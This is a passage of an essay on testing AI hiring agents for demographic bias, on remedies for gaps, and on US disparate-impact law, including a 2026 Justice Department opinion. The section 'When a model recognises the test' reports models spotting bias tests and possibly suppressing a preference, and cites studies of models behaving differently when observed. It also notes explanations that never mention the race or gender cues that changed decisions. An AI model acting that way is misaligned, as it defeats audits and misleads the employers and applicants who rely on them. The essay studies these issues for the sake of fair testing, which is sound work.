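With too few cases, a test can't show a statistically significant gap, however biased the model is. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, began with six patient cases. When a shuffling test compares two groups on six cases, there are only 64 ways to assign the labels. Even if one group does worse in every case, 2 of the 64 produce a gap at least as large, so the p-value can't fall below 3.1%. That is too high to survive a correction for the seven comparisons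 they were making, and they relied on 50 further cases instead.

### A bias that seemed to depend on the question

Noise can't explain every contradiction between studies. Some have found that models favour minority applicants, and others have found the opposite in overlapping sets of models. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) proposed that the results differ because of the form of the question, and tested this on 14 models with 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. The applicants' names each suggested one of four racial groups. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

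When the models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also had small advantages. When the models ranked the appeals, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind White claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, but that difference could be due to chance. The rankings showed no effect for Black claimants.

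When the appeals were identical apart from the names, most models gave everyone the same amount of money almost every time. Lukk then disguised the comparison by pairing the names with different stories and rotating them, so that each group had each story equally often. Equal division almost disappeared, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction. Such an average is above zero by chance even for fair models, especially when the stories differ. Both gaps are also small compared with the extra $469 that claimants received when their trouble came from outside causes rather than their own choices.

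### Asking again in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs where the law regulates decisions more closely. They took 12 applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage from AgentFairBench, combined them with Lukk's 40 names, and sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications. Unlike Lukk, Vohra and Ravikiran explicitly allowed ties in the rankings.

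The study's main question, set before any data were collected, was whether the hiring gap between Black and White names reverses when candidates are ranked instead of rated. It did not. The study also had 36 planned comparisons, covering three domains, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names each compared with White names, and women's names with men's). None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

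Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the 36 comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/36, the second with 2 × 5%/36, and so on. It accepts every result up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results, and it is less strict than comparing every p-value with 5%/36.

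Two results came fairly close to significance. Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, and each gap would have been significant if tested alone. The lending gap is three standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.3%, but with 36 tests the smallest p-value has to be below 0.14% unless other results are strong too. A slight ratings advantage for Black names therefore remains plausible, equal to one extra point for roughly every 21 applications.

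Failing to find a gap does not show that any gap is small. To test whether any gap was small, Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests. In these tests, the tester chooses a margin in advance and concludes that the gap is smaller than the margin only if the gap's whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin of zero. Their margins were Lukk's published gaps, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions.

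For hiring ratings, the interval reached 0.084 points, just inside the margin. Ratings in lending and triage also fell inside it. The first set of hiring rankings was much too small, with an interval that reached 0.174 positions, so the researchers collected 3,000 more rankings and reduced it to 0.052. Because they decided to do this after seeing the first estimate, the result is somewhat weaker evidence than one planned from the start. The comparison is also between Black and White names, whereas Lukk's clearest ranking penalty was for Asian names.

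The ranking results rule out much less outside hiring. The smallest gap the study could reliably detect was 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, about 2 and 3.5 times Lukk's penalty. The study would probably have missed a penalty as large as his in either setting. The intervals also leave out run-to-run variation, because the researchers used temperature 0 wherever they could and did not measure the remaining noise.

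**Planted gaps.** To check that their analysis could find a disparity at all, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings:

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes well, but those for the two smaller gaps can't be distinguished from zero, and the disputed gaps are about that size. The same researchers also ran Lukk's original appeals through their five models. Both effects pointed in the direction he had found, but both could have been due to chance. His result may therefore depend on something in the charity appeals, or on forcing models to rank identical people.

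In the study, applications listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher than they otherwise would have. This was about twice the largest demographic effect on the rankings, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. If a tester always listed the White applicant first, the order alone could produce a racial gap larger than any the study found. Rotating the names through every position prevents this.

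A similar accident happened within the study. When the researchers reworded the instructions for a smaller set of applications, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. Their selection method had assigned weaker applications to Black names. Under the original instructions, these applications averaged 2.96, while those with White names averaged 3.39. On the same applications, the effect of the rewording was 0.01 points.

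### When a model recognises the test

Four identical applications with four conspicuously different names don't look like ordinary work. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what the request had been for. They asked openly in one version and offered five possible answers in another, including a test of fairness or demographic bias. The table shows how often the models called the request such a test:

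| Earlier request | Asked openly | Given five options |
|---|---|---|
| One application under names from four racial groups | 89% | 100% |
| One application, varying only a hobby or neighbourhood | 89% | 100% |
| Four different applications, names varying by race | 2% | 70% |
| Four different applications, no racial contrast | 5% | 74% |
| A single application | 0% | 10% to 96%, depending on the model |

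When given a list of options, the models chose the fairness answer for 74% of disguised requests that contained no racial contrast, so the list itself evidently suggests that answer. The open-ended question is the better guide for disguised tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem more generally, in that a question that reliably shows whether one model recognizes a test can do little better than chance with another.

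When a test is obvious enough for a model to recognize, a clean result is almost no evidence that the model treats applicants equally. The models tied all the applications that were identical except for names signaling race. They would do this whether they had no racial preference or had one and suppressed it for the test, so an employer could present the ties as perfect equality even if the models were biased. Real applicants are never identical, and when the applications differed, the models never tied all four.

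Lukk noticed that models divided money equally when only the names differed but not when the reasons for need differed, and thought they might be responding to a recognised test of race or gender. But the reason for need is relevant to the decision. Vohra and Ravikiran tested an irrelevant detail, a hobby, and the models also tied applications that differed only in that detail 100% of the time. This weakens Lukk's explanation, since the models may simply give identical cases identical ranks. The study can't separate the two explanations, however, because the models also took the hobby comparisons for bias tests.

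Experiments elsewhere have given mixed results on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values skewed their answers in a donation task. Adding a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the skew, which is causal evidence, but about a different kind of bias. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) stresses that recognising a test differs from acting on it, and cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models complied noticeably differently when they appeared to be under observation.

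Testers can avoid much of the problem by showing the agent one application at a time, as Gao and colleagues did. When shown only one application, no model identified it as a bias test without being asked. If the agent's real job is to rank people, testers can put the names on applications of different quality and rotate which name goes on which application.

### What a credible test reports

For an agent that scores job applications, the minimum is modest:

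1. **Repeats.** Testers should run every copy at least twice, preferably three times, and publish the noise floor for the exact model, instructions and settings in use. Young and Matthews found that the same reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. With 36 applications, six names and three runs, a test needs 648 calls. At the August 2026 prices that Morla and colleagues paid for Haiku, this would cost about $1.30.
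2. **The smallest detectable gap**, in units that matter to applicants. Young and Matthews showed that differences in pain ratings were below one point out of ten, but said openly that their first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.
3. **Several formats**, including the one the agent uses at work. The signal of race or sex should vary as well. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that switching between signals of the same group changed GPT-5.2's results 5 to 18 times as much as rerunning the same request. Wording adds noise of its own, which Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured by rephrasing the test questions without changing their meaning.
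4. **A planted gap** about as large as the smallest one that would change who gets an interview. AgentFairBench's software check takes 25 points off Black women's scores, roughly ten times the largest reliable gap the benchmark found in real models. Passing that check shows that the software works, but not that it would notice a gap of two points.
5. **The number of comparisons**, including the ones that found nothing, and the correction for them. Young and Matthews made 1,386 in their second study. About 69 would have looked significant by chance at the 5% level, and after correction none did.

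## Closing a gap, and when the remedy is itself discrimination

Once a tester has shown that a gap is real, the employer has to decide what to change. A change that gives more interviews to one group usually takes some away from another, so US law restricts the remedies as well as the original discrimination.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The search for an alternative that works about as well and leaves a smaller gap has four steps:

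1. Produce many candidates. For a scoring model, this means training it again with different data, inputs or settings. For an agent, it means changing the language model, the instructions or the information the agent sees.
2. Run every candidate on applications that nobody used to build it, and record its accuracy and impact ratio.
3. Discard any candidate that another one beats on one measure and at least matches on the other.
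4. Choose among the rest, and measure the winner again on a further set of applications.

Suppose the employer in the running example tries five versions of its agent, each of which interviews 108 of the 1,000 applicants:

| Version | Suited people interviewed | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88 | 72 | 36 | 0.75 |
| No deduction for career breaks | 88 | 66 | 42 | 0.95 |
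| Work sample added | 92 | 70 | 38 | 0.81 |
| Shorter instructions | 85 | 68 | 40 | 0.88 |
| Cheaper language model | 80 | 65 | 43 | 0.99 |

The employer can discard the original and the version with shorter instructions, because removing the deduction gives a better ratio than either and finds at least as many suited people. Among the other three versions, those with better ratios find fewer suited people. The cheaper model has the best ratio but finds eight fewer suited people than the original, so the employer could defend rejecting it.

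### Why equally accurate models treat groups differently

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that less discriminatory alternatives almost always exist. They point to model multiplicity, meaning that many models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people.

For example, suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and half of each group is suited. A model that rejects 15 suited women and selects five unsuited men is right about 80 people, and it selects 60% of the men and 20% of the women. Another model might reject five suited and select five unsuited applicants of each sex, which also makes it right about 80 people but means it selects half of each group.

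Some of this variety comes from chance, since developers often train on the data in random order or on a random part of it. Their own choices, such as what the model predicts, add more. Black and colleagues cite models trained on US tax records that had less disparate impact when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud. That change required no new data. Developers often miss such alternatives because they compare models only on accuracy.

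A model that makes few mistakes has few to redistribute. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated where this limit begins. They define a model's utility as the share of suited people it selects minus λ times the share of unsuited people it selects, where λ reflects how costly the second kind of mistake is. A model has an alternative with no gap and at least the same utility if its own utility is no higher than

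*U** = 1 − min[*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋] × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their base rates (*p*₁ is the higher), and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the total numbers of suited and unsuited people.

If 120 of 600 men and 40 of 400 women are suited, a perfect agent selects 20% of the men and 10% of the women. Selecting 40 unsuited women as well closes that gap with the least loss of utility. They are 4.8% of all the unsuited applicants, so with λ set to 1, *U** is 0.952. An agent that selects half of the suited applicants and 2.5% of the unsuited ones has a utility of only 0.475, so its employer could in principle replace it with an agent that has no gap and a higher utility. But the proof assumes that somebody knows who is suited, and ordinary training methods may not be able to find such an agent.

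Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But under the same generous assumptions, a company can efficiently find a model that is nearly as good, so the difficulty of finding the best one is a weak reason not to search.

### Gains that vanish on new data

The version of an agent with the lowest measured gap may have got that result by chance. Suppose 100 versions all have a true gap of three points, and each measurement has a standard error of two points, as in the running example. If the errors were independent, the version with the lowest measurement would appear to favour women by about two points. On new applicants, its expected gap would still be three points.

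Laufer and colleagues tested how much of the improvement remains on data not used to choose the model, using one dataset on American incomes and another on German borrowers. For each method, they trained 10,000 models, randomly sampled up to 100 of them, chose the one with the smallest gap on one part of the data, and measured its gap on another part. They repeated the sampling 2,000 times.

On the income data, every method reduced the gap, by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points compared with the average candidate. Some models also gained utility, while another lost a little. On the German data, none of the reductions was statistically significant, probably because the dataset was much smaller and the gap was already tiny. The chosen model had the smallest gap on new data in less than 2% of the draws, compared with 1% for a model picked at random from the 100.

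A company that searches in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues argue that courts shouldn't punish the company for that.

Hindsight creates a related problem in lawsuits, because a rejected applicant's expert can see how the agent treated real applicants, which the employer couldn't know when it chose the agent. The expert could write a rule that selects exactly the people recorded as suited in the old data and everyone in the new data. This rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no gap on the new, but be useless for hiring. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that an alternative should count only if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate on future applicants and have a significantly smaller gap. A court should be more sceptical if the alternative is far more complicated than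 the original, since complicated models more easily fit the quirks of old data.

Companies object that a search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule, which is to train another model only while

expected reduction in the gap × value of a one-point reduction > cost of training

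If another model costs $50 and the company values a one-point reduction at $5,000, it can stop once the expected reduction from the next model falls below 0.01 points. The company doesn't know the expected reduction, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability, which the company can show to a court. In tests on credit and housing data, each model after about the 60th improved the result by only hundredths of a percent.

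The rule has two weaknesses. The company sets the value of a reduction, so a company that cares little about the gap can stop early. The guarantee also covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, while changing the inputs or the outcome to predict may reduce the gap more.

### When a company rejects the alternative

Upstart, which uses machine learning to approve loans, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic White applicants, as Black and colleagues describe. It then tried every possible subset of the model's inputs, along with different training settings, and found several versions with smaller gaps.

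The monitor treated a version as equally accurate if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original model's. Upstart objected that the alternative would reduce its models' accuracy too much, and it refused to use the monitor's method. The search had taken almost two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

The monitor's standard is reasonable if the company has plenty of data. With little data, the range is wide, so a clearly worse model can pass. Agreeing in advance on the largest acceptable loss of accuracy would be better.

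Black and colleagues conclude that companies should have to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they deploy a model, because rejected applicants rarely have the data or money to do so. They propose making a reasonable search part of the employer's business-necessity defence. Some courts required something similar in the 1970s, but the 1991 Act requires the applicant to demonstrate the alternative. The Act also refers to the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before *Wards Cove*, although the law was unclear then too. It is still disputed whether the alternative has to be equally effective and how much it may cost.

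Statistical methods may give applicants some help. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) proposes a way to prove, with little data and computing power, that an alternative exists, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a formal test of whether one exists.

### Removing names, giving instructions and editing the model

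An employer that uses a finished language model can try three repairs without retraining it.

The simplest remedy is to remove names, but other clues to ethnicity and gender remain. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 résumés suited to jobs in Singapore into 4,000 versions without names, each suggesting one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. A candidate's languages were enough to infer ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped to infer gender.

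AI tools that applicants use to write their résumés can also add clues to their gender. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen models write German résumés from identical qualifications under different names. Gender remained detectable after the researchers anonymised the text and made its wording gender-neutral.

Tests of whether removal worked can also be misleading. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons in which a model had to choose between two résumés. The selection-rate ratio was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination but came from the forced choice and the order of the résumés.

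A second repair is to tell the model to be fair. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this with 111 real IT résumés, changing the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They tried four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to a long statement of principles. One, taken from the earlier study by Tamkin and colleagues, forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

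In a simple test with a yes-or-no answer, the instructions worked, and gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. The models also favoured women over men, though generally by less.

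Asking the three commercial models to give brief reasons before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Tan and colleagues found that asking for explanations may increase bias, so an employer can't assume it will help.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity on Meta's careers page had caused the preference, but the gap stayed about the same when they deleted those passages. The gap also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir. They conclude that the parts of a prompt interact unpredictably, and that an instruction does not remove the information about race and gender from the model, so that information can still affect decisions.

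High acceptance rates in the simple test may also be part of the explanation. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, which left few borderline cases. Once the researchers added context, Mistral accepted only 40%. The simple test may therefore have hidden some of the bias that the instructions seemed to remove. High acceptance rates can't explain everything, because Gemma-3 27B also developed a gap with the added context while still accepting 83% of candidates.

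Reading the models' reasons would not have exposed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the group signal changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, it accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government experience was transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

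The third repair changes the model's internal representations. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every fragment of text into a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for texts about Black people and texts about White people, and used the difference to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. When the model read a résumé, they moved every list to the midpoint along each direction:

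*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original list, *u* is the direction, *v*·*u* is the list's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If texts about Black people averaged 4 and texts about White people averaged 2, every list would move to 3.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The directions came from invented texts unrelated to the résumés, yet the edit also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

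The edit has side effects. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. With the added context, Gemma-3 12B accepted 67% of candidates instead of 54%, so an employer would have to check again whether it was choosing suitable people. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which employers don't have when they rent a closed model. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White candidates and only two genders.

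*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) also supports the idea that a model can give fair answers while containing a usable signal of race. In the paper, pushing a model along a race-related direction turned approvals into denials. A direction calculated from two sets of White names, or two sets of Black names, had much less effect. A signal inside a model isn't discrimination unless it affects decisions, but it is a good reason to repeat the tests whenever the employer changes the instructions.

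### Which remedies carry the most legal risk

A remedy generally carries more legal risk the more directly it uses group membership in decisions about individuals. Kim (2022) sorts the main options in *Race-Aware Algorithms*.

Removing something invalid is the safest way to close a gap. Suppose supervisors consistently gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues, and the employer stops using those ratings. In Kim's view, this doesn't discriminate against White applicants, because they had no right to benefit from the biased ratings. The same reasoning applies to removing irrelevant features, such as being named Jared or having played lacrosse in high school, which one screening model reportedly linked to good job performance.

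Choosing among finished models is somewhat riskier. The employer uses group data to compare impact ratios, but the agent it chooses never receives that data. Black and colleagues argue that no individual decision therefore depends on the applicant's race. However, the employer chose the agent partly because of the group results, and opponents could challenge that choice.

Training with group data is riskier still. A developer can have the training program minimise

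prediction error + weight × gap between groups

The finished model doesn't receive the applicant's race, but it may learn to reward proxies for race until the gap closes. Kim thinks it is uncertain whether this is legal. Developers have a stronger legal position if they can give a reason for each change, such as unreliable data, than if they are only aiming for proportional results. Karvonen and Marks's edit also relies on group data prepared in advance, but it moves everyone to the same midpoint instead of raising one group's scores, so it should be easier to defend.

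Setting separate thresholds for men and women is the riskiest option. The employer could equalise selection rates by interviewing men who score at least 80 and women who score at least 78, but a man who scores 79 would then lose an interview because of his sex. Telling an agent to add two points to women's scores would have the same effect.

Some employment agencies used to report test results as percentiles within racial groups, so two people with different raw scores could receive the same result. A National Academies committee had recommended keeping a role for score adjustments in one such referral system. Congress banned the practice in 1991 with an Act that forbids employers to change anyone's score on an employment-related test, or to set separate pass marks, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Wisconsin Attorney General's *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992) discusses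 this provision.

An agent's score for a résumé may not count as an employment-related test. Kim notes that the ban might not cover a model that relies on a person's history instead of their answers to set tasks. An employer would be unwise to depend on that, because using separate thresholds would still expose it to an ordinary disparate treatment claim.

### Ricci and the problem of timing

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how a remedy can become discrimination. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the captain exam, 64% of White candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and the same share of Hispanic candidates, so each group's pass rate was 0.59 times the White rate. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and refused to use the results. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed the exams sued.

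The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The Court held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, and that fear of a lawsuit did not justify it. The city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable for disparate impact if it had used the results. A large gap in pass rates was not enough without strong evidence that the exam wasn't job-related, or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller impact.

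In the running example, an employer that discards a completed shortlist only because its impact ratio is 0.75 would be taking a serious risk. The employer would be much safer if it also had evidence that screening without the deduction for career breaks finds just as many suitable people. A documented search for alternatives is therefore useful evidence for the employer as well as for rejected applicants.

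The Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. An employer should therefore compare versions of an agent before using one on real applicants, because people already on a shortlist could lose their places if the employer switched versions later.

### The dispute over race-aware design

Some legal scholars assume that a race-aware algorithm needs special justification. According to Kim, Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, treats adding a race-based fairness constraint to a model as disparate treatment. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that courts will probably regard fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". These scholars then look for a defence in the Supreme Court's affirmative action decisions.

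*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023) made that defence much harder to use. The Court struck down race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, and warned universities against achieving the same result indirectly. The decision concerned the Constitution and Title VI, so it doesn't directly settle what Title VII allows private employers to do. But if affirmative action is no longer a strong defence, more depends on whether a remedy counts as discrimination in the first place.

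Kim argues that many race-aware remedies are not themselves discrimination. She distinguishes awareness of race from a racial classification, which applies racial criteria to individuals. For example, Texas guaranteed university places to students in the top tenth of each high school class, partly to increase racial diversity, and the Supreme Court showed no concern about that plan. Justice Scalia, a firm opponent of racial preferences, wrote that a state could favour small or new businesses to help groups excluded in the past.

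Kim reports that another legal scholar, Deborah Hellman, makes a different distinction, between collecting racial information and using it. Hellman holds that collecting it doesn't trigger the strictest constitutional review. This would protect the measurement of selection rates, even if the results later influence policy. Hellman also distinguishes generalisations about a racial group from statements that merely refer to race, such as a witness's description of a suspect.

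Kim goes further and argues that even giving a model information about race can sometimes be lawful. If unstable housing predicted reoffending less well for Black defendants, a model without that information might overstate their risk. This is her most vulnerable claim, because the model would treat two people who differ only in race differently. She made it before *SFFA*, and a court today would probably be less receptive.

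The opposing view is that the purpose of the choice can make it discriminatory, even if the chosen agent never sees anyone's race. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII Is Unconstitutional*, holds that even neutral actions intentionally discriminate against the group that loses if their purpose is to alter racial balance.

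The two sides test the running example differently. Suppose the employer switches to the agent that ignores career breaks, and six men lose interviews as a result. If a tester puts women's names on the six men's applications and reruns the new agent, it still rejects them, so the agent isn't treating the men worse because of their sex. Opponents would change the employer's motive instead of the names. If the employer hadn't wanted to interview more women, it would have kept the original agent, and the six men would have had their interviews.

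The "because of" test in *Feeney* gives the opponents some support, since an employer that ranks agents by impact ratio chooses between them partly because of their effect on a group. Kim replies that no single model is correct, so nobody is entitled to the result a particular one would have produced. This is persuasive when an employer compares several agents before launch, but less so once an agent is in use, because its logs can show who would have been interviewed.

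An employer has the strongest case if it would have made the change even without a gap. Evidence that career breaks don't predict job performance would justify dropping the deduction for every applicant, and the employer could then argue that any loss to the six men was not because of their sex.

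## The constitutional dispute over testing for disparate impact

Critics of race-aware design object when an employer chooses an agent because it leaves a smaller gap between groups. In an opinion dated 9 June 2026, the Justice Department raised a similar objection to the legal rule that makes employers worry about the gap. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, had asked whether Title VII's disparate impact rules were constitutional as her agency had applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered that they were not.

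If courts agreed, a comparison of selection rates would lose much of its legal force in hiring. It could still help show intentional discrimination, but it would no longer be the first step in a claim that doesn't require proof of intent.

### How a ban on unequal effects could itself discriminate

The argument runs as follows:

1. Equal protection promises equal treatment, not equal results, so an unintended gap does not violate the Constitution.
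2. Government may not discriminate by race, and it may not press private companies to do so either.
3. Nearly every job requirement disadvantages some protected group, so nearly every employer could face a disparate impact claim.
4. Defending a requirement in court is slow and expensive. Many employers will find it easier to watch the racial totals and adjust their decisions until the totals balance.
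5. Disparate impact liability therefore pushes employers to decide by race, and the government is responsible for that pressure.

The main example is New Haven, which threw out its firefighters' exam results and lost the resulting case, *Ricci*. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the case as showing that the law encourages employers to respond to a racial gap with race-based decisions, because the city discriminated to avoid a liability that it could not show it faced. The city's loss might also suggest that the law already deters such decisions. The Supreme Court decided *Ricci* under Title VII and left the constitutional question open.

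The opinion reads disparate impact as a tool for detecting hidden intentional discrimination, without declaring the statute void. Under this reading, an employer is liable only if such discrimination is significantly likely. It follows *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case about the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court held that the Act imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intent, even though Congress had amended it to ban certain discriminatory results.

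The fourth step is a factual claim about how employers behave, and it describes an employer using an agent less accurately than it describes a fire department. New Haven had one completed exam and could either use the results or discard them. An agent makes a lawful response easier, because the employer can rerun 1,000 applications without the deduction for career breaks, and no applicant's sex enters any decision. However, it is just as easy to write an unlawful instruction that adds two points to every woman's score, and applicants would never see it.

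The argument is also stronger for race than for other traits. Courts review racial classifications most strictly and sex classifications somewhat less strictly. The opinion expressly excludes age discrimination, because the Constitution gives age no special protection. A test showing that an agent disproportionately rejects older people would therefore keep its legal value even if the opinion were right. However, courts disagree on whether job applicants, as well as employees, can bring such claims.

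### What an easier business-necessity defence would mean

The Office of Legal Counsel proposes three corrections to the way the EEOC has applied Title VII and considers all of them essential. One concerns business necessity. Under the 1978 federal guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact normally has to validate the procedure by showing that scores correlate with job performance, that the procedure samples the actual work, or that it measures a trait the job requires. The guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for the first method, 19 for the second and 25 for the third.

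Under the opinion's interpretation, an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Courts would presume that selection procedures are related to the job, and an employer could be liable only for a practice with no plausible connection to the job.

The opinion's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high-school graduation, which are very close to the two requirements that the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel explains that case by the serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair description of the company, but it wasn't the Court's reasoning. The Court accepted the finding that there was no discriminatory intent and ruled against the company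 anyway.

In a case about an agent, the choice of standard could decide the outcome. Suppose an agent interviews 108 of the 1,000 applicants in the running example, and only 24 of the 108 are suited to the job. A random draw would include about 22, so a validation study would show that the agent is almost useless. Under the easier standard, the employer could reply that reading applications is a sensible way to choose whom to interview. The applicant would then need evidence that the agent's judgements have no plausible link to the job, for example that it awards points for playing lacrosse or that its decisions on identical applications change almost at random.

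*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes the existing rule as one of the few legal incentives to check that hiring software works as advertised. Burrows chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025. In a case from that period, the agency won relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test, although many had already done the work successfully. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job. A standard that required only a plausible connection might have let the company keep using the test.

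The presumption does not apply when an employer's aim is racial diversity, which the Office of Legal Counsel holds can never be a business necessity. The Office also holds that disparate impact rules protect majority groups as much as minorities. If an employer told its agent to reward experience with diversity programmes in order to hire a more diverse workforce, and White applicants did worse as a result, they could bring a claim and the presumption would not protect the employer.

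### What strict causation would mean

Another correction would require the applicant to identify a particular practice and show that it caused the gap. She would have to allege supporting facts when she filed suit and prove them later. Selection rates alone would not be enough, because they don't show its cause.

An agent is well suited to this kind of proof. In the running example, rerunning the agent without the deduction for career breaks shrinks the gap from 3 points to half a point. Nobody could have rerun a season's hiring at the salmon cannery in *Wards Cove* to get similar evidence.

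Only the employer or its vendor can rerun the real applications, and a rejected applicant must make her allegations before a court will order either to hand anything over, when she may know little beyond her own rejection. She could run a paired test on the same commercial product or cite a published one, but neither would use the employer's instructions. A strict causation requirement could therefore make agents among the hardest selection tools to challenge in court, even if they are among the easiest to test. The 1991 Act's exception for processes whose elements cannot be separated for analysis would then matter much more to her.

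The Office of Legal Counsel also objects that the guidelines make the employer look for the component that causes a gap. Without that duty, an employer would have less reason to replay the agent's steps one at a time, and an applicant would be less likely to find results from such replays in the employer's files.

### What proof of an equally effective alternative would mean

The remaining correction would require the applicant to prove that a less discriminatory alternative serves the employer's goals just as well, taking into account cost and other burdens. She would lose if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable.

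The version of the agent without the deduction seems to meet this standard, because it interviews 88 suited people, as many as the original. But that result comes from one set of applications. Suppose the two versions agree on 96 of their 108 interviews, and half of each version's other 12 choices are suited. For future applicants, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in the number of suited people interviewed would run from about four fewer to four more. An employer could call a possible loss of four good candidates debatable.

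To narrow the interval to one person in either direction, the tester would need about 16 times as many applications, with reliable information on who was suited. Even then, the tester could show only that the two versions differ by less than some margin, because no test of a finite sample can prove that two agents are exactly equally good. Much would therefore depend on whether courts accepted a margin at all. Upstart would probably have won under this standard with its objection that the fairer lending model was less accurate.

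The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that an employer who refuses an improvement with no downside probably wanted the gap, while an employer who refuses one with a significant downside probably had an ordinary business reason. That reasoning makes sense if the purpose is to find hidden intent, but less sense if it is to remove unnecessary barriers, because a barrier can be unnecessary even if removing it has a small downside.

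### The replies from Congress and the Supreme Court

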